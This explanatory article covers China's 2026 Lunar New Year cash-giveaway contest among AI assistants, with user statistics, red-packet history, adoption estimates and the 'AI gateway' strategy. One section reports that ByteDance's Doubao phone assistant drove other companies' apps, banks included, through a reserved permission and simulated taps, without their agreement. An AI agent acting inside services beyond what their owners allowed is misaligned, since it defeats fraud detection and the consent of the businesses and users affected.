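# Doubao and the 2026 Lunar New Year giveaway contest between China's AI assistants

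## What happened, and why do Chinese internet companies give away money at New Year?

In the weeks around the Lunar New Year of 2026, four Chinese internet companies paid people to try their AI assistants, chatbots that answer questions, make images and in some cases order food or book tickets. Baidu announced 500 million yuan in gifts and Tencent 1 billion. Alibaba then pledged 3 billion (about $431 million), according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). ByteDance named no cash total, but The Information listed 100,000 prizes, including humanoid robots and electric cars, and cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan. On 25 February, Pan and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had won the contest. It passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, New Year's Eve, while Tencent's Yuanbao peaked at 50 million and Alibaba's Qwen at 30 million.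 These figures come from AICPB.com, a private tracker of AI products, and other counts from the same weeks differ widely from them.

The sums in English-language coverage are worth checking, because Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million and translation software often turns ten of those units into "10 billion" instead of 1 billion. *Doubao Enters Spring Festival AI Red Packet Competition* (Deep News, 2026), for example, gives Alibaba's, Tencent's and Baidu's sums as 30, 10 and 5 billion, each ten times too high.

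### The contest day by day

Most of these dates come from Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026) and *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), and from the newsletter Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI War* (2026). If a date comes from elsewhere, its line names the outlet.

- 25 January: Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways.
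- 26 January: Baidu's giveaway opened, with an end date of 12 March.
- 1 February: Tencent's giveaway opened in the Yuanbao app.
- 2 February: Alibaba announced its 3 billion yuan.
- 6 February: Alibaba's first vouchers went out through Qwen, and the rush caused outages, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* reported.
- 6 February: WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, blocked the link that people were using to share Qwen's vouchers, according to TRT World (2026).
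- 7 February: Alibaba extended the Qwen campaign, again according to TRT World.
- 10 February: ByteDance opened Doubao's New Year campaign, Deep News reported.
- 14 February: The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition and consumer-protection regulator, summoned seven platform companies and warned them against excessive competition.
- 14 February: ByteDance released Doubao 2.0, a new version of the model behind the assistant, according to iTiger's *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*.
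- 15 February: The nine-day public holiday began.
- 16 February: Doubao held prize draws during the Spring Festival Gala, the New Year's Eve show of the state broadcaster CCTV.
- 17 February: Tencent's giveaway ended, and Alibaba said it would extend Qwen's promotions again.
- 18 February: Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily and 114 million monthly users.
- 25 February: AICPB published its figures and Reuters reported them.
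- 3 March: The last of Qwen's extended coupons ran out, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026).

### The companies and their assistants

Each of the four assistants relies on an older and much larger business. Baidu runs China's dominant search engine, and people reach its assistant, Ernie, mostly through a button inside the Baidu app. Pekingnology points out that the 202 million monthly users Baidu claims for Ernie are search users who pressed that button, so adding them to the search engine's total would count them twice. Tencent owns WeChat, which most people in China use for messages and many use for payments. Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, was small until the company added models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. By September 2025 Yuanbao had about 33 million monthly users, according to Caixin.

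Alibaba's main business is online shopping, mostly through Taobao, and its affiliate runs the payment app Alipay. Alibaba named its assistant Qwen only in November 2025. By the start of the contest, the app had more than 100 million monthly users, compared with about 163 million for Doubao, according to Asia Society. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, has run Doubao since August 2023. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) gives Doubao 155 million weekly users in late 2025, the most of any AI app in China. As of 2 February, ByteDance also had an exclusive AI cloud partnership with the Gala but had not announced a plan to give away cash, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026).

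None of the four companies could expect the new users to pay soon. Semafor's *Chinese AI apps turn to cash handouts to lure users* (2026) quotes an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, who said consumer AI apps in China do offer subscriptions "but nobody's paying for them". The companies were paying people to use their apps and hoped to find revenue later.

### What counts as a user

Almost every claim about the contest uses one of three counts. Daily active users (DAU) is the number of different people who open an app on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the same count over a week or a month.

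Suppose 10 people open an app every day. On New Year's Eve the app offers a prize, and 90 other people open it once and never return. It has 100 daily active users (DAU) on New Year's Eve and 10 the next day. Its monthly active users (MAU) also total 100, although an average of only 13 people a day opened it over the 30-day month. A company can accurately quote either the peak or the monthly figure, but neither is a good measure of how many people regularly use the app. Measuring that requires retention, the share of people gained in a campaign who still use the app after it ends.

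Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who told Michigan Public (2026) that he was a loyal Doubao user, is one of the 90. Over the holiday he ordered a free milk tea through Qwen. That one order made him a daily user of Qwen for one day and a monthly user for February. He could also be counted as a Doubao user that month, so adding up the apps' totals can count the same person more than once.

Dividing DAU by MAU gives a rough check. In *互联网流量价格触底回升了*, the Sinolink analyst 裴 (2019) wrote that this ratio is usually between 0.1 and 0.3 for Chinese mobile apps, with Douyin exceptional at 0.6. In the example above, the ratio is 1 on New Year's Eve and 0.1 the next morning.

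### Red packets and the bank card

A red packet (also called a red envelope, or *hongbao*) is a gift of cash in red paper that older relatives traditionally give to younger ones at New Year. Tencent added a digital version to WeChat in January 2014. Users could send money to one friend, or to a group with the amounts split at random (Global Voices, *WeChat Users Send Virtual Envelopes Worth Real Money for Chinese New Year*, 2014). Alipay and the social network Sina Weibo had tried the idea earlier on a tiny scale. Alipay's users sent 1.64 million yuan this way over the 2013 festival.

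The packets were commercially useful to Tencent because the money moved through WeChat Pay, a payment service it had launched only in August 2013, and people had to link a bank card to get it. More than 8 million people did so during the seven-day holiday in 2014, according to Pekingnology, and users claimed roughly 40 million packets.

A year later, in 2015, Tencent took red packets to television when WeChat partnered with CCTV on the Gala. CCTV has broadcast the show every New Year's Eve since 1983, and Shen puts its 2018 audience at more than 1.1 billion. According to Chan (2019), in *How Baidu went all out for its Spring Gala red-packet sponsorship*, its earlier sponsors made watches, bicycles and sewing machines, and later ones made home appliances and liquor. During the 2015 show, viewers shook their phones at set moments, and some won a random sum or a coupon through WeChat's "shake"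 feature. Shi (2015), in *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts*, reported 11 billion shakes, with a peak of 810 million a minute at 10:34 pm.

Tencent paid for only part of the 500 million yuan giveaway. TechNode's *WeChat Payment Clear Winner in Tencent Alibaba Digital Lucky Money War* (2015) lists JD.com, Huawei and Haier among the businesses that supplied the cash and coupons, and The Low Down's *Seeing the unseen* says that third parties bore most of the cost. The giveaway got people to link their bank cards to WeChat Pay. 广告人干货库 (2023), a Chinese trade publication for advertisers, counts 200 million cards linked in two days and 300 million users of the service by May. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, compared the episode to Pearl Harbor.

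People kept exchanging WeChat red packets in later years. South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China* reported that 516 million people did so over the 2016 holiday. By 2019 the figure was 823 million. Once people had linked a card, they could keep sending each other packets with their own money, so Tencent did not need to keep funding them. The phone-shaking promotion was not the only reason the habit lasted, as the same article cites a Barclays report that credits Tencent's subsidy of bank handling charges with encouraging repeated use.

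### Baidu's 300 million

Baidu took the Gala slot in 2019 and gained much less from it. It also had a payment business to promote. Winners had to link a bank card to Du Xiaoman, Baidu's financial arm, to withdraw their money, according to Caixin's *China’s Internet Giants Hand Out Billions of Yuan in Digital Red Envelopes* (2019). WeChat blocked the campaign's links, saying they enticed users, much as it did with Qwen's links seven years later.

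Published accounts put the giveaway at 900 million, 1 billion or 1.9 billion yuan, mostly because they cover different days. China Daily's *春节红包大战* (2019) describes a plan to give away up to 1 billion in the run-up to the festival and another 900 million on New Year's Eve, which adds up to the 1.9 billion that Chan reports for the eight-day campaign. Yicai Global and 財華社 (2019) both give the 900 million figure, which covers only the Gala night. Caixin reports 1 billion for the whole holiday, most of it during the Gala, which does not fit this split and may be the 900 million rounded up.

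Baidu said that its app grew from 160 million to 300 million daily users during the campaign. QuestMobile, a firm that estimates app use, put the number on New Year's Eve at 240 million, so the peak is uncertain. The figures from before and after the peak are more reliable because Baidu gave them to investors. Chief executive Robin Li said on an earnings call that the app had 161 million daily users in December 2018, according to StatementDog's transcript, *百度 (BIDU) 2018 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Baidu (2019) reported 174 million for March, the month after the Gala.

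That is a net gain of 13 million, or about one in eleven of the 139 million extra people Baidu counted at the peak. Some of the 13 million would probably have come anyway, since Baidu's stated growth rates imply that the app added about 6 million daily users between December 2017 and March 2018, when it had no Gala deal. If the campaign produced the whole gain, 1.9 billion yuan comes to about 146 yuan for each additional daily user. If it produced half, the cost per user doubles. According to the brokerage Sinolink, cited by 广告人干货库, Baidu's app had lost all but 2% of its new users within seven days. Both figures can be true because the daily user count also includes lapsed users who came back.

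財華社 explained at the time that people leave a search engine as soon as they have their answer, and Baidu had no system of user accounts to keep them. The linked cards also didn't break up the payment market, where Alipay and Tencent already had a combined share of more than 90%.

Baidu's management called the campaign a success. But Baidu reported that its selling and administrative costs rose 93% in the first quarter of 2019, to 6.1 billion yuan, and that it made an operating loss of 936 million yuan, compared with a profit of 4.6 billion a year earlier. In *业绩压力凸显，组织及人事改革继续*, an analysis for CITIC Securities, 许 and 肖 (2019) noted that this was the company's first quarterly loss since its stock-market listing, and blamed it on Gala marketing and wider losses at Baidu's video subsidiary, iQiyi.

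### The other sponsors, and the return in 2026

Baidu's case was typical of the sponsors that followed WeChat. The table compares their peak user figures with later ones. The sums for 2016 and 2021 come from Qu and Feng's *ByteDance kicks starts its payment service with cash giveaways*, the 2017 sum from Caixin, the 2018 sum from Shen, and the 2020 sum from Dai's *Short video app Kuaishou to give out record 1 billion yuan* (2019). The 2022 sum and all user figures except Baidu's come from 广告人干货库.

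| Gala | Partner | Giveaway (yuan) | Daily users on New Year's Eve | Daily users later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Alipay | 800 million | 270 million | 110 million in mid-June |
| 2017 | Alipay | 200 million | 378 million | 149 million in mid-June |
| 2018 | Taobao | nearly 1 billion | no figure | no figure |
| 2019 | Baidu | 1.9 billion over eight days | 240 to 300 million | 174 million in March |
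| 2020 | Kuaishou (short video) | 1 billion | 282 million | 250 million, about the level before the Gala |
| 2021 | Douyin | 1.2 billion | 580 million | 490 to 510 million after the holiday |
| 2022 | JD.com (online shopping) | 1.5 billion, including goods | no figure | no figure |

Douyin held on to the most, but it had been growing very fast before the Gala, so the show may have had little to do with it. The companies had another reason to want the slot. The South China Morning Post described the partnership as a sign of financial power and of political blessing from Beijing. In 2021 Douyin got it only after Pinduoduo, a shopping company then in the middle of a scandal, lost it at the last minute.

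By January 2023 enthusiasm had faded. Less than two weeks before that year's Gala, nobody had announced a red-packet partner, and 广告人干货库 expected the custom to die out. It blamed the decline on later sponsors using the Gala to increase traffic to apps people already had, whereas WeChat had used it to establish a new product. But JD.com returned in 2024, alongside the social app Xiaohongshu.

The 2026 giveaways were smaller than those of 2021. Tongji University (2021) published a count of almost 11 billion yuan in red packets, coupons and subsidies from seven platforms at that year's festival. In 2026 Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba announced a combined 4.5 billion, and Morgan Stanley estimated the total for all four companies at a little over 8 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. But the companies again had a new product to promote. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff that he wanted to repeat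 WeChat's red-packet breakthrough with Yuanbao, though it was far from clear that a chatbot has anything that keeps users the way a linked bank card does.

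## How many people in China used AI, and what had the government asked for?

Almost everyone in China was a possible new user of WeChat Pay when Tencent added red packets to it. AI assistants had spread much further by January 2026, though estimates differ by hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 16.3% of people in China used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) in the second half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that publishes statistics on internet use twice a year, gives 42.8%, or 602 million people, for December in its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026).

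Microsoft's percentage covers only people aged 15 to 64, but even applied to all 1.4 billion people in China, it would give about 230 million users, far below CNNIC's count. If Microsoft is right, most of the people the companies paid in February had probably never tried AI, whereas CNNIC's count would mean that a large share of them already used it, often in a rival's app.

### How CNNIC and Microsoft count

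CNNIC surveys residents aged six and over across mainland China by calling random landline and mobile numbers, and weights the answers to match each province's population. It counts anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months as a user, even if they only asked a chatbot one question. The definition also covers AI built into other products. Among users, 86.0% had used an AI app, 41.4% an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 22.8% an AI feature inside another app.

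CNNIC puts the survey's sampling error at no more than 0.64 percentage points, at 95% confidence. That margin doesn't include errors that arise because people refuse to answer or are unsure whether something they used was generative AI.

CNNIC's percentages are shares of the whole population, but some coverage reports them as shares of internet users. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) makes this mistake with the June 2025 figure of 36.5%. The 515 million users were about 46% of China's internet users, and that share reached 53% by December.

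Microsoft doesn't ask anyone. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain that the company starts from diagnostic data sent by Windows computers and tablets, which record visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They drop people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, then scale up the result:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

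In a made-up country where 30% of Windows users visit AI sites and the device factor is 0.4, the desktop share is 12%. If phones carry 1.5 times as much internet traffic as computers there, the method assumes that 18% of people use AI on phones. Adding the two gives 30%, and subtracting an estimate for people who use AI on both (12% of 18%, or about 2%) leaves 28%.

Misra and colleagues used no data on AI use on phones for the phone part of this estimate. They assumed that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their internet use, which they concede is difficult to validate. The assumption looks especially doubtful in China because, by CNNIC's count, 99.6% of internet users go online by phone and only about a third by desktop computer, and most AI users use apps.

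Another problem with the Windows data is that Misra and colleagues blend a country's result with the global average where unusually few people agree to share their data. If a country's rate of agreement is half the global rate, half its estimate comes from the global average. Misra and colleagues also warn that the data for China are partly limited.

Microsoft's data seem to leave out most of what people do in Doubao's phone app. Microsoft gives DeepSeek an 89% market share in China for 2025, which is hard to explain otherwise, since by Caixin's figures Doubao was the country's most used AI app late that year. CNNIC's survey suggests the same. About a third of its AI users, or some 203 million people, had used AI through a web page. That is 14% of the population, close to Microsoft's 16.3%, though the match may be a coincidence.

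A third estimate, of roughly 335 million monthly users or 24% of the population, falls between the other two. It is based on QuestMobile estimates reprinted in CNNIC's report. QuestMobile estimated that people spent 510 million more hours in AI apps in December 2025 than a year earlier, a rise of 176.7%, which implies a total of about 800 million hours. It also estimated that the average user of an AI or internet company's own AI app spent 143 minutes in it that month. Dividing the total by that average gives the number of users, if both figures cover the same apps.

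CNNIC's 602 million is therefore a reasonable count of people who had recently tried AI, though many of them rarely used it. Microsoft's figure is probably too low for China, even as a measure of regular use.

### China, the United States and the figures for 2026

Microsoft's data are the only data here that cover China and the United States with the same method. The table shows them next to CNNIC's. The 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and two news articles. ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) summarizes the next edition of Microsoft's report but leaves out China, and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports a later CNNIC publication.

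| Period | China (Microsoft) | United States (Microsoft) | World (Microsoft) | China (CNNIC, end of period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | – | – | – | 17.7% (249 million) |
| First half of 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | 15.1% | 36.5% (515 million) |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% | 16.3% | 42.8% (602 million) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16.4% | 31.3% | 17.8% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | 33.0% | 18.8% | over 50% (over 700 million) |

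By Microsoft's measure, the American share was 12 points higher than the Chinese one at the end of 2025 and 15 points higher by March. If Microsoft misses much of the phone use in China, the real gap is smaller, and there may be none. CNNIC's 42.8% for China is higher than Microsoft's 28.3% for the United States, but the first is based on what people remember over six months and the second on what computers recorded. American surveys don't resolve the question either. The Pew figure that Misra and colleagues cite, 23% of US adults, counts only people who have used ChatGPT.

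The two Chinese series were close at the start of 2025 but diverged as CNNIC's count more than doubled in six months and Microsoft's barely moved over the year. Growth mainly in phone apps would produce this pattern.

Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 are also a poor measure of the giveaways' effect, because the promotions ran in phone apps, where Microsoft has no direct data. Its figure for China rose by 0.1 points in those three months, against 3.0 points for the United States, but this is weak evidence that billions of yuan in gifts brought almost nobody new to AI.

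CNNIC's figures show no obvious jump either. The number of users rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, compared with 87 million in the previous six months and 266 million in the six months before that. But the latest number may not come from a new survey. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes it as an estimate. *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the shares of people using AI for four purposes, including 76.0% for answering questions and 47.8% for making or editing images and video. All four are identical to December's, so CNNIC seems to have carried them over. If it also projected the 700 million total from December's, that total can't be used to measure the effect of the giveaways.

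### Who had not tried AI

In December 2025, about 523 million internet users had not used generative AI in the previous six months, and most of them were over 40. CNNIC publishes separate age breakdowns for internet users and AI users, which can be combined to estimate the rate of AI use in each age group.

| Age | Internet users (millions) | AI users (millions) | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
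| 6 to 19 | 204 | 159 | 78% |
| 20 to 29 | 144 | 128 | 89% |
| 30 to 39 | 208 | 132 | 64% |
| 40 to 49 | 181 | 91 | 50% |
| 50 to 59 | 214 | 61 | 28% |
| 60 and over | 173 | 31 | 18% |

AI use had little room left to grow among people in their twenties but a lot among older groups, who were already catching up before the campaigns. People under 40 made up 74.6% of users in June 2025, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, and 69.7% by December. The number of users aged 60 and over rose by 9.4 million in the same six months, to 30.9 million. Spring Festival was a convenient time to reach older people who had never used a chatbot, since people in their twenties go home to their parents and grandparents for the holiday.

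About 370 million of China's AI users, or 61%, had no education beyond secondary school. That group grew by 48 million in the second half of 2025.

Much less is known about small towns and villages. CNNIC counts 314 million rural internet users but doesn't split AI users into urban and rural. Its closest figures are by occupation, with people who work in farming, forestry, herding or fishing making up 2.3% of AI users and rural migrant workers 1.9%. Neither figure is a good proxy for rural AI use, because students, shopkeepers and retired people live in villages too. CNNIC also found a wide gap in general digital skills, with 57.8% of urban internet users proficient in at least one task such as copying and pasting text or installing software, compared with 33.2% of rural users. That gap would make it harder for an assistant to spread in the countryside, but it doesn't measure AI use.

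### The 70% target

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI Plus" in August 2025. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the research institute MERICS, gives its main targets as 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI deployed everywhere by 2035. (An agent is software that carries out tasks for its user.)

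Press reports often treated this as a target for the share of people using AI. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* says 70% of the population must use AI by 2027, which would be nearly a billion people. Arcesati's wording doesn't support that reading because it lists kinds of product, so a phone with AI functions could count toward the target even if its owner never opened Doubao.

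Chinese officials use the word "penetration" for more than one kind of share, so the word alone doesn't settle the question. In one short article, People's Daily uses the same term, 普及率, for the share of the population that uses generative AI (over 50%) and the share of larger manufacturers that have adopted AI (over 30%).

The 2030 target is also hard to interpret as a share of people. Ninety percent of the population is about 1.27 billion, and China had 1.125 billion internet users in December 2025, or 80.1% of the population. That share rose by 1.5 points during 2025. At the same pace it would reach about 88% by the end of 2030, so more people would have to use AI than go online. But China was roughly on course for the 2027 target, even on the press reading. Seventy percent of the population is about 984 million, and CNNIC's official count of AI users would reach about that number by the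 end of 2027 if it kept growing by roughly 95 million every six months.

Arcesati sees the numbers as signals of where Beijing wants party officials and companies to put their effort, not as enforceable targets. She says the detailed plans come from provinces and individual sectors. Chatbots for the public are a small part of the plan. CNNIC's review of progress under "AI Plus" covers science, industry, consumer spending, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and Arcesati expects industrial uses to be a big focus.

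### Did policy cause the giveaways?

The Wire China (2026) makes the fullest case that low adoption and government policy lay behind the spending. Citing Microsoft, it says 16.3% of people used generative AI in 2025, although Microsoft's figure covers only working-age people in the second half of the year. It also notes that the Communist Party's Central Committee called in October for more use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance. The article argues that Chinese models are far from meeting those aims, so ordinary consumers need a push from red packets.

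This is the writer's inference, as the article quotes no company that gives policy as its reason for spending. Its one outside expert, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, talks about China's shortage of computing power and the companies' need for revenue. The inference would be stronger if a company had told its staff or investors that it paid for users in order to help meet the "AI Plus" goals.

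Policy may well have made the companies more comfortable about spending so much on AI, but there is little evidence that it made them do it. Pony Ma's stated aim for Yuanbao was commercial, to repeat the success of WeChat's red packets. New Year giveaways were also more than a decade old by the time of "AI Plus". In mid-February the market regulator warned the companies about excessive competition, which would be odd if the state had asked for the campaign. Other parts of the government may still have encouraged it, since one agency can want more AI users while another worries about price wars.

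The claim that adoption was low is also weaker than it looks. CNNIC counted 353 million new users in 2025, before the giveaways began. By December generative AI had almost as many users as online food delivery, which had 630 million. Most Chinese internet users had evidently tried AI without being paid to, but they didn't use it much. QuestMobile estimates the average AI app user's time at 143 minutes a month, which is less than five minutes a day. People who use an assistant so little have little reason to stay loyal to it, so the companies could hope to win over each other's users as well as the 523 million people who had yet to start.

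## Why did the companies think one assistant could become the main way into online services?

People who joined a free chatbot in February 2026 brought its owner no money. The companies paid to attract them because each hoped its assistant would become an AI gateway, where people start when they want to buy, book or pay for something. People in China usually open a separate app for each service or go through WeChat or Alipay, which bundle many services. A company that controlled the first step could influence every later step.

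### How a gateway would make money

China Daily's *Tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival campaign* (2026) uses a cinema booking to explain the idea. A user tells Qwen they want to watch a film nearby. Qwen recommends cinemas, books the seat through the ticket app Taopiaopiao and takes payment through Alipay, all in the same chat. Alibaba or its affiliate owns all three services.

Without Qwen, the same person might have opened Taopiaopiao or its rival Maoyan and looked through the films and cinemas there. When the person uses Qwen instead, Taopiaopiao still sells the ticket but can't show them advertisements or other films along the way, and Maoyan loses the sale without a chance to compete for it. If there are five cinemas nearby and Qwen suggests three, the other two have a reason to pay for a place on the list.

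The owner of the assistant can therefore charge businesses for customers, or send the customers to its own services. Sang Jitao, a Beijing Jiaotong University professor quoted in China Daily, expects an agent built into a phone's operating system, able to reach any app on the phone, to become "the new gatekeeper of user access". A chatbot like Qwen, however, can only reach services that connect to it.

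In November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company could charge merchants when a customer's agent deals with theirs, according to *小微日活3000万*, a commentary on the results call (卫夕指北, 2026). Lau put WeChat's revenue in the hundreds of billions of yuan a year and said that adding 10% or 20% to it would be considerable. That would be tens of billions of yuan a year, compared with the 1 billion that Tencent gave away at New Year. Lau was describing what Tencent hopes to see within 6 to 12 months.

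The companies were in a hurry because they expected early habits to last. Asia Society's *China 5* calls the Lunar New Year holiday the most valuable time of year to make an assistant people's default, since hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones. The case for hurrying depends heavily on habits lasting, because being first is worth little if people switch assistants easily.

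### What each company could gain or lose

Alibaba could already handle most of a purchase without outside help. On 15 January 2026 it connected Qwen to Taobao, Alipay, its instant-delivery service and its travel site Fliggy (符小茵, 2026, commentary in 深蓝财经). Kyle Chan of Brookings told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public republished, that Alibaba sees the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online.

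Alibaba also had a shopping business to defend. In an example from 符小茵, a shopper asks Doubao to find the best-value phone. Taobao may still make the sale, but Doubao has done the searching and comparing. Taobao then has fewer chances to recommend products, and merchants have less reason to advertise there.

Tencent's aim was mostly defensive. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* describes the danger that people would get used to solving problems in Doubao or Qwen instead of on Tencent's social platforms. According to Longport, Lau told investors in November 2025 that WeChat would ideally offer its own agent one day. WeChat already had people's messages, a payment service and mini-programs (small apps that run inside it), so an agent there could learn what users wanted and get it for them. Yet Tencent spent its 1 billion yuan on Yuanbao, a separate app.

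Pony Ma seems to have doubted the idea of a single gateway. Yicai's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* reported that at the January staff meeting he called Alibaba's integration of Qwen "commendable" but warned that an all-in-one AI product might not appeal to everyone. TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* reported that he also admitted Tencent had "moved too slowly" in AI. Tencent could afford to lose 1 billion yuan if no gateway appeared, so the giveaway makes sense as insurance against a rival owning one.

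ByteDance had the most popular assistant and, in Douyin, a huge audience to promote it to. Douyin users can message Doubao as they would another person on the app. Douyin also sells goods, so an assistant that recommended them could bring ByteDance more sales. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes proposals in China to treat AI agents as gatekeepers under competition law, which could stop Doubao from steering shoppers to Douyin. ByteDance owned fewer travel, meal and payment services than Alibaba, so Doubao had to rely on other companies for much of what Alibaba's assistant, Qwen, could do in-house.

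Baidu's search engine was already a gateway to online services because it affects which businesses people see first. People have less reason to search when an assistant answers their questions directly, so Baidu needed them to ask Ernie rather than Doubao. Dao Insights suggests that Baidu also saw the campaign as a chance to show it could turn its well-regarded AI research into products that ordinary people use, which it had struggled to do.

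### The dispute over ByteDance's phone assistant

Two months before the giveaways, ByteDance tried to reach other companies' services without asking them. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan phone with a Doubao assistant in its operating system. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. The assistant could operate Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo and the travel app Trip.com, none of which ByteDance owns.

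The M153 was a prototype for developers and people in the industry, but ByteDance also wanted to put the assistant on other makers' phones, which would have given it a much larger audience. Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) reports that Doubao's app had 172 million monthly users in September 2025, while assistants preinstalled on phones had about 535 million users.

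The assistant read the screen and simulated taps and swipes using INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own software. Apps could not distinguish the assistant's taps from the user's, and their developers didn't have to build a connection for Doubao or agree to anything.

Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told people to turn the assistant off before continuing, according to Lv, Li and Zheng's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. On 3 December, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Soon afterwards, Taobao and other Alibaba apps were reportedly blocking logins too, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). On 5 December, ByteDance announced limits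 on the assistant's use in financial apps, some games and schemes that give users rewards, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025).

The restrictions seem to have come from companies rather than the government. A source told TechNode that reports of regulators summoning ByteDance's executives were untrue (*ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone*, 2025).

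The apps had good security reasons to object to the assistant, though Tencent and Alibaba may also have wanted to keep a rival from coming between them and their customers. Banks, which have no shopping traffic to protect, objected too because they couldn't distinguish the assistant's actions from a customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. Sacks describes a viral video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have set off its existing security controls. Doubao's team said the assistant needed the user's permission and would not make payments itself, but Pony Ma called its approach "extremely unsafe and irresponsible".

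Events in the autumn of 2026 are better evidence of a commercial motive. When ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant in September, it let developers refuse access to a whole app or only to particular pages and actions. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, including 65 linked to Tencent and 23 linked to Alibaba, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). A company worried only about payments or private messages could have closed those pages and left the rest open.

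The 151 also include the AI apps Yuanbao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) attributes the AI apps' refusals to competition and control, while accepting that banks, games and social apps have real security concerns. ByteDance's list doesn't give the developers' reasons, so any account of their motives is an inference.

Tencent and Alibaba evidently took the phone assistant seriously. But their refusals are also a strong argument against one assistant becoming the main gateway, because Doubao's phone assistant can't shop on Taobao without Alibaba's permission or send a WeChat message without Tencent's. People with the phone can still open those apps by hand, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

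### Why people might not stay with one assistant

Even an assistant that could use every shop might not keep its users. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal points out that chatbots are free and easy to switch between. People can keep several on one phone and use whichever has the best offer. Li Hao, the delivery driver who took Qwen's free milk tea, went straight back to Doubao. Before most of the campaigns had started, Ma Jinnan (2026) warned in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* that Tencent's money might attract only people who "grab the red envelopes and leave".

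Supporters of the giveaways often compared them with the contest over mobile payment. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group, told NPR that "history is repeating". But WeChat Pay had two advantages in 2015 that a chatbot lacks: users had to link a bank card only once, and their friends used the same network. People needed WeChat to receive a WeChat red packet, so each new user gave others a reason to join, whereas Doubao answers questions equally well whether or not anyone else in the family uses it.

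In January, Tencent was testing Yuanbao Party, a product meant to make Yuanbao more social. If friends used it together, each of them would find it harder to leave.

The payment contest didn't produce a single winner either. Alipay and Tencent shared the market, and people could keep both apps. Neither company profited quickly. In November 2015, nine months after the Gala promotion, *Tencent Q3 Earnings* (Cendrowski, 2015) reported that payments were still reducing Tencent's profits.

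### What could make an assistant harder to leave

The companies' best answer to Khawaja is that switching gets harder once an assistant knows its user's preferences, can pay on their behalf and connects to the services they use.

Linked payment is probably the weakest of these ties, although it looks most like WeChat's advantage in 2015. Qwen can use a person's Alipay account to pay with one tap and find the delivery address, so a new user has almost nothing to set up. Yuanbao has a similar connection to WeChat Pay, so anyone who already has both payment apps can move between the two assistants without entering a card number. Tencent gained in 2015 by persuading people to link a card for the first time, but by 2026 linking a card was no longer much of an obstacle.

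Stored preferences could matter more, because a new assistant would have to learn them again. Doubao's phone assistant can remember that someone likes iced coffee without sugar, although Sacks notes that users have to turn this memory on. In the consumer version, a user can ask for a car to the office and the assistant will confirm the usual address (Ma Tong, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*).

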